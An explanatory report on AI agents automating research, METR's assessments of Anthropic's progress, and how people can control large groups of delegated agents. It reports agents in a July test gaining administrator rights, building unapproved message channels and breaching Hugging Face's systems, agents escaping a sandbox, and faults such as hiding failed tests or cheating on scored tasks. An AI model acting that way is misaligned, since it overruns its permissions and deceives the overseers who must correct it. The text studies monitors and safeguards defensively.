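This comes closer to measuring useful work, because an agent that writes a lot of bad code gets no credit for it. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they kept the hardest ones for themselves, agents would succeed more often than they would on research as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier account from September, an AI classifier judges success only where it can establish how the task turned out.

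In the same account, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters a good deal, since over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

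Other figures measure only effort, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end counts as much as one that makes a discovery. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how fast that use was growing.

### Can agents choose the experiments?

Claude already carries out some well-defined experiments better than people do. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in real training, because the gain depends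 heavily on how inefficient the code was at the start.

A group of Claude agents also worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from 0 per cent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents, which shared findings as they worked, reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

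Anthropic then tested judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the person's. It rated Claude's better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. But in 127 other moments where the person had chosen well, it rated Claude's better only about 20 per cent of the time.

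Newer models seem to be much better at AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so coding skill could not explain the result.

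TasteVal measures how well models choose experiments within a task that people have set. Choosing the task may be a different skill, since models in the TASTE experiment did little better than chance at choosing between safety proposals.

### What people still decide

People at both companies still choose goals, divide up computing power, set evaluation standards and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents write.

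People have delegated evaluation to AI agents more than they have the other decisions. Claude reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, and judges whether coding sessions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Automated monitors also check what agents have done. IT之家 reports that they flag about 100,000 conversations a week for further examination, about 50 of which reach a person.

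Staff can also lose track of work they formally direct. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

The pace of progress may become unmanageable even if people keep making the main decisions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research because it could not fully automate the work. METR replied that progress could still speed up massively if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

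METR also found the evidence in that report inadequate. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 employees chose it, their answers would be consistent with a chance close to zero or one of almost 50 per cent.

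Five of the 16 employees did not choose that answer at first. When Anthropic followed up, four gave it and one never answered the question directly. The company still reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use can't help a company decide whether a new model is safe to use internally, because the public hasn't used it yet.

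### Is AI progress speeding up?

If agents are making research much faster, models should be improving faster too. To look for this, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

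On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic may have improved faster than its rivals, its earlier scores may have been too low, or both.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain. Progress has sped up before without much help from agents. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started to build reasoning models. Money is another possible cause. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that fast-growing revenue lets companies buy more computing power.

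Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Its public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and described a larger one, above twofold, as plausible.

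The main reason to expect a limit is that research needs computing power as well as labour. A researcher who has ten times as many ideas cannot test them all on the same number of chips, and writing the code faster doesn't make a long training run finish sooner. How much this matters is in dispute. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent thought that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required gain at about fivefold, and Kwa puts it at about 3.5-fold.

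METR's later finding fits the lower estimates better, if AI caused most of the acceleration. The finding does not settle the question, because nobody knows how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working by October. A rate that has doubled once will keep doubling only if each model speeds up research enough to make up for discoveries getting harder to find.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three ways this could develop. In the first, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls because good research judgement does not come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which it considers most likely, agents do most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, the pace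 depends only on computing power, and people mostly try to verify what the systems have done.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the article, told Axios in May that by the end of 2028 there would more likely than not be a system that could make a better version of itself on request (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* argues instead that full self-improvement is a distant prospect and will probably need several breakthroughs. Agents' recent gains in choosing experiments are some evidence against that view, but they do not refute it, because people still set every task on which those gains appeared.

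Anthropic is least certain about alignment in the future where AI systems build their successors. Such systems might discover better ways to align AI, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. But today's rare cases of misalignment might also compound from one model to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Anthropic also says people might not manage to build the tools they would need to determine which of these was happening.

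### How small faults could add up

Suppose each new generation of models has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a lasting fault that nobody detects, such as a tendency to hide failed tests. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If an outside check caught nine in ten of these faults before a model went into use, the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent per generation and about 2 per cent over 20 generations.

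These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the 1 per cent. They also hold only if faults in different generations are independent, nobody repairs an old fault, and the check never gets weaker. The next table changes some of these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance of a lasting fault after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| 1% chance in each generation, no check | 18% |
| The same, with a check that catches 90% of faults | 2% |
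| The check's catch rate falls by five percentage points each generation | 11% |
| No check, and the 1% chance grows by a tenth each generation | 44% |
| The chance grows by a tenth and the check weakens as above | 34% |
| No check, constant 1% chance, but each generation has a one-in-five chance of repairing an inherited fault | 5% |

Anthropic's worry is closest to the case that gives 34 per cent, where faults become more common and people get worse at finding them. Either change could happen. A model that hides failed tests may also hide them when it evaluates its successor, and subliminal learning could pass the habit on through data that look harmless.

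The assumption of independence can also fail if every generation is trained with the same method, because a flaw in that method might affect all of them or none. In the extreme case, the chance of any fault stays at 1 per cent however many generations there are. But repeating a check would then add very little protection, since a check that missed the fault in the first model would probably miss it in the other 19.

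Repairs could accumulate as well as faults. In the last row of the table, the chance levels off at about 5 per cent and stays there even after hundreds of generations. The drop in misbehaviour in Anthropic's small models and in the AIDE² system is some evidence that repairs can build up in this way. But both projects measured performance in ways that the agents could not easily game. Developers would need to keep inventing new tests to find the faults that existing ones miss.

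The calculation also doesn't account for how serious a fault is. Most lasting faults would probably be harmless or merely annoying, so the chance of losing control because of one would be lower than 18 per cent. Limits on computing power would also help by slowing the arrival of new generations, giving people longer to find a fault before the faulty model helps to train the next one.

### What a coordinated pause would require

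Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and they would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides disputes. The industry statement *Pacing the Frontier* later asked for government help in developing tools for such a pause.

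The hardest part of a pause is verifying it. Companies can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and any company that continued in secret could take the lead. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change who was ahead. Critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. According to Outlook Business, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused the company of racing ahead while asking the government to save people from it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, called the proposal rhetoric before a planned share offering.

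Choosing a trigger would also be difficult. An agreement could, for example, take effect when AI leads half of a company's research, but Anthropic's estimate of that share currently comes from its own model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data, which would make its figures more credible if the evaluators could publish their findings.

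OpenAI's experience in August suggests that an agreement would have to cover computing power as well as particular models. In the week after the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work it analysed. OpenAI calculates that researchers offset about 85 per cent of that fall by moving computing power to other models. If a pause applied only to the most advanced models, companies could still use the same chips to develop methods for the next ones.

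## What separates controllable delegation from unmanaged autonomy?

A company can control work that nobody watches closely. A ferry company's managers do not ride on every sailing, yet most passengers reach the right port on time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that fits such cases. Someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the outcome is not a foregone conclusion, such as the sun rising.

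Bengio and colleagues' definition is about influence over an AI system. This one also covers cases where people lose control of what they care about but no AI gains control. One of the paper's examples is a court swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI. Under this definition, control is also a matter of degree and depends on who is trying to achieve what. For example, a manager may control when the ferries leave without controlling what each refund agent writes.

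### What control requires

Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves. They list four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances change. This fails if a goal is unattainable or if nobody can abandon it.
- They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, over and over. The loop fails if information arrives late or leaves out something important, if people freeze or refuse to change course, or if they act too late.
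- They need what W. Ross Ashby, an early cyberneticist, called requisite variety: enough different responses to deal with whatever may go wrong. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year.
- Whoever does the work must have goals that fit the overall goal wherever the two meet. A delivery company need not care that a driver wants to learn the guitar.

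People also have to be willing to use a response. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could presumably have stopped the cybersecurity test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

None of these requirements involves commanding every part of a system. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who, with a dog, controls a herd without controlling each sheep at every moment. The comparison suggests that one person might control thousands of agents. Its weakness is that agents, unlike sheep, can tell one another about gaps in the controls.

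### Ten agents, then ten thousand

Suppose a manager at the ferry company supervises ten agents that maintain the booking system and handle refunds. Each agent proposes six lasting changes a day, such as a new shared note or an edit to another agent's instructions, and each change takes five minutes to review. The manager can review all 60 changes in five hours. If the port closes, the manager can give all ten agents new goals before lunch.

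Ten thousand such agents would propose 60,000 changes a day. Reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours each. A lone manager could only let the proposals pile up or approve them unread, which the company could have predicted before it started the first agent. Chin and colleagues describe a similar failure in a factory, where a person overseeing an assembly process too complex to follow cannot decide what to do and so does nothing.

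Errors are harder to contain when they spread faster than the manager checks for them. If every agent loads the shared notes once an hour and the manager checks them once a day, a wrong note may have reached all 10,000 agents 23 hours before anyone looks at it. Larger groups are also more likely to include agents that behave in rare ways. If one agent in a thousand would look for a way around its limits, a group of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a group of 10,000 will include about ten.

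The manager can regain some control by reviewing a random sample of 60 proposals, which takes the same five hours as before. If 5 per cent of proposals are bad, the sample will include at least one 95 per cent of the time, however large the group is. But if only one proposal in 10,000 is bad, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. Sampling therefore works for common faults, but for rare faults that could do serious harm, the company needs limits that apply to every agent in advance, such as a payment system that blocks refunds above £200 unless a person approves them.

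### Who gave permission, and for how long?

Such limits must still hold when agents hand work to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as giving out tasks and also transferring authority and responsibility, making the role and its boundaries clear, and having some basis for trust. By this standard, agents on the July message board assigned one another many tasks but had no authority to transfer, so an agent that posted "GO" could not authorise anything.

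Ordinary computer permissions were not built for these chains. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that they assume fixed users, explicit requests and unchanging limits. It proposes giving agents authority for a limited time and narrowing access each time they pass work on. For example, if the manager lets one agent pay refunds of up to £200 until Friday, that agent could let another pay up to £100 until Thursday, but could not raise the limit to £300 or extend the deadline to Monday.

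*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that could support such a rule. A responsible person issues it to one agent, it expires on a set date, and the person can revoke it sooner. The arrangement in OpenAI's sandboxes was much looser, with many agents sharing one login.

Narrow permissions can add up to broad ones, as with the two ferry agents that together put passengers' details on the internet. The company therefore has to limit what the agents can do as a group, partly by deciding which of them may communicate.

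Permissions can also be wider than anyone intended. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) discusses a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public project. The agents did not need to escape the test environment, which worked as designed but let them do more than the testers meant to authorise.

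A company's limits on its agents also apply only within its own systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. OpenAI had planned its July test for the first and simplest setting, but once agents reached Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face had to lock them out.

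Reid and colleagues also list failures that arise between agents. The people overseeing them can be overwhelmed before they can intervene, and the agents' messages can gradually become unintelligible to people. Agents can also take control of shared infrastructure or gain abilities as a group that no member has alone. All of these happened to some degree in July.

### Eight tests

These accounts suggest eight tests of whether people control the work they delegate to agents, though none gives the list in this form.

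| Test | A group of agents passes if | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | People have set an attainable goal and made clear what is off limits | Setting goals |
| Approved channels | Agents communicate only by routes that people chose and can watch | Sensing |
| Limited permissions | Agents can reach only what the task needs, and only while they need it | Requisite variety, because less can go wrong |
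| Outside check | A check that the agents cannot alter covers both their results and their conduct | Sensing |
| Usable record | People can find out which agent did what, and when, in time to act | Sensing |
| Approval of lasting updates | Changes to shared memory, scaffolds, training data or weights wait for a person's approval, or for a test that people set | Deciding |
| Safe way to give up | An agent can report that a task seems impossible and do no worse than if it had cheated | Changing goals |
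| Working stop | People can halt the whole group quickly, and know who may order it | Intervening |

Designing a safe way for agents to give up is difficult. Suppose an agent scores 1 for solving a task or cheating unnoticed, and 0 for failing or being caught. If an honest report of failure also scores 0, training will favour any cheating that sometimes works. If the report scores 0.3, cheating earns a higher average score only when it has more than a 30 per cent chance of going unnoticed. But the agent will then also score better on average by giving up on a legitimate problem that it has a 20 per cent chance of solving. A company that wants agents to attempt something as hard as Navier-Stokes therefore cannot simply reward them for stopping. It could instead have the report alert a person, who can change the task.

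These tests let agents try any idea within the task. Chin and colleagues warn that rules for keeping subordinates aligned usually reduce the number of ways they can respond to a problem, so it makes sense to put the strictest rules where mistakes can do serious harm. A bad idea for a mathematical proof wastes some computing power and then fails the check, but an unauthorised connection to another company's server can do harm immediately.

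### The two runs side by side

The next table applies the tests to OpenAI's Navier-Stokes run and the Hugging Face incident. "Outside review" means the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and "OpenAI's word" means only OpenAI has described the matter.

| Test | Navier-Stokes run | Evidence | Hugging Face incident | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Passed: people set the problems, and a valid proof would complete the task | OpenAI's word on the prompts | Partly passed: instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness, but many tasks were probably impossible | Outside review |
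| Approved channels | Passed, if agents used only the messaging within their groups | OpenAI's word | Failed: agents built their own message board | Outside review |
| Limited permissions | Apparently passed: agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet | OpenAI's word; details unknown | Failed: agents gained administrator rights and entered other companies' systems | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
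| Outside check | Passed for the proof; unknown for conduct | Anyone can check the proof in Lean | Failed: the scorer checked only the flag, and no monitor read the agents' reasoning | Outside review on the scorer; OpenAI's word on the monitor |
| Usable record | Unknown: OpenAI counted the messages but does not explain how anyone reviewed them | OpenAI's word on the count | Failed: a record existed, but the people who could have acted did not understand it in time | Outside review on the record; OpenAI's word on the response |
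| Approval of lasting updates | Partly passed: people chose to change the model during the run, but how they tested the new version is unknown | OpenAI's word | Failed: agents shared notes and tools that nobody had approved | Outside review |
| Safe way to give up | Unknown | None | Apparently failed: agents rarely gave up, though whether they had a way to do so is unknown | OpenAI's word |
| Working stop | Unknown: people moved agents between problems, but OpenAI describes no emergency stop | OpenAI's word | Failed: OpenAI began stopping the test eight days after agents breached Hugging Face | OpenAI's word |

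Outsiders can judge the agents' conduct in the Navier-Stokes run only from OpenAI's statement that it kept the same strict safeguards as in all its evaluations of frontier models. The July test was also such an evaluation, which makes the statement less reassuring. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by September, so its safeguards had probably improved. But about two weeks after the Navier-Stokes run, other OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox during training.

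Access to the stored copy of the internet may not have been read-only, although the description suggests it was. In May, agents used a service for controlled web access to send data to outside sites, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company does not explain whether the Navier-Stokes agents used the same service or what had changed since then.

The evidence on the July incident is much better, partly because outsiders saw the agents' records, but Wijk and colleagues found those records very hard to use. The store that agents used as a message board contained about 20 million files and directories, about 1.2 million of which encoded the agents' messages and files. Many messages were strings of capital letters and abbreviations that made little sense without their context. The records of individual agents showed roughly when each agent started and finished but not when it took each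 action, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. Even a nearly complete record can therefore be of little help to someone who has an hour to decide whether to stop a test.

Shutting everything down also took far longer than ordering the shutdown. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building a company-wide tool to find and halt tests according to the type of agent or task.

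The runs differed in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one cause. They used different models and numbers of agents, and the September run came after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The July agents were instructed to break into software, with the usual filters turned off, whereas mathematical work rarely requires entering another company's servers. The two runs are also famous because one was a triumph and the other a disaster. Some ordinary runs may have failed most of these tests without doing harm, or passed most of them and still gone wrong.

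To separate the causes, OpenAI would need nine sets of runs with the same model and tasks: one with every safeguard, and eight that each omit a different one. It could not easily use the main July model for this because it has blocked its own researchers from using that model.

### What do the message rates imply?

The Navier-Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours, or about 510 a minute. The July agents posted 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or about 10 a minute. If control depended on reading everything the agents posted, the Navier-Stokes run should have been about 50 times as hard to control.

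If each message took one minute to read, the company would have needed about 510 people reading at any moment to keep up with the Navier-Stokes agents, or more than 1,500 across three daily shifts. For the July board, it would have needed about ten at a time, or 30 across three shifts. Some hours would have been busier and some of the files were long, but a company of OpenAI's size could have found 30 readers for five days, so the volume of messages does not explain why the attack went unnoticed.

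People would not have had to read everything on the board, either. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files concerned the attack. A random sample of five would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of these, although the reader would still have had to make sense of it. Even one message about something harmless would have shown that isolated agents were communicating. Finding the channel is enough to reveal a breach when all messages are forbidden, but if the channel is approved, someone has to judge what the messages mean.

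This supports part of Davenport's view that people can oversee perhaps fewer than ten agents. Ten agents writing at the Navier-Stokes rate would send about 31 messages an hour, which one person could easily read. The limit is reasonable when someone has to follow each agent, for example because nobody can check the result or because the agents can act in the outside world. It is much less convincing when agents work in a sealed environment on something people can verify. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing what each of 10,000 agents did to produce it.

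The mathematician does need to know that the environment is sealed, and larger groups make this harder to ensure. Ten thousand agents will test any limit many more times than ten will, whether deliberately or by accident. Larger groups therefore need better safeguards, even if size doesn't set a fixed limit on what people can control.

### Can other AI systems do the overseeing?

Only software can read 8.5 messages a second at a reasonable cost. Suppose an AI monitor flags 95 per cent of the messages that show misconduct, but also one harmless message in 1,000. If 27 of the 2.7 million messages showed misconduct, it would flag about 26 of them and 2,700 harmless ones. Staff would receive an alert every two minutes for 88 hours, and only about one in 100 would be genuine. Staff would probably soon start to ignore the alerts.

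A second monitor could examine the alerts more carefully before they reach a person. It should run on a different model from the first monitor and the agents, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

Companies can reduce the problem by leaving less to an AI monitor's judgement. Ordinary software can block a forbidden connection, or raise an alarm when a new administrator account appears, without interpreting an agent's reasoning. AI monitors can then read what remains, while people examine the most serious alerts and a random sample of everything else. The agents must not be able to change a monitor's instructions or send it messages.

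People may still be too slow to act on an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the Navier-Stokes agents sent about 15,000 messages in half an hour. For the most dangerous actions, software would have to pause the agents before a person had looked at the alert. A false alarm would do little harm if the company could save the agents' work and resume it later. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which is a reason to practise using such systems before an emergency.

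### What could still go wrong after a pass?

A company might contain its agents without controlling them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after that summer's escapes but fell behind in detecting a loss of control. Agents in a sealed sandbox could still be hiding their failures or working towards the wrong goal. If they were helping to build the next model, the company might eventually release a model with the same fault.

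A passed test also applies only to the system tested, and OpenAI changed the model partway through the Navier-Stokes run. Small changes to a company's network can also open gaps, so OpenAI's technical report recommends testing security controls continuously. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

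Criminals could pass all eight tests with agents that did exactly what they were told. A company can also control its agents without the public controlling them. If everything OpenAI has stated about the Navier-Stokes run is true, the company controlled it, but outsiders can confirm only that the proof is correct. That may be acceptable for a proof, but when agents could harm people outside the company, those people have good reason to want independent investigators to see the agents' records before anything goes wrong.
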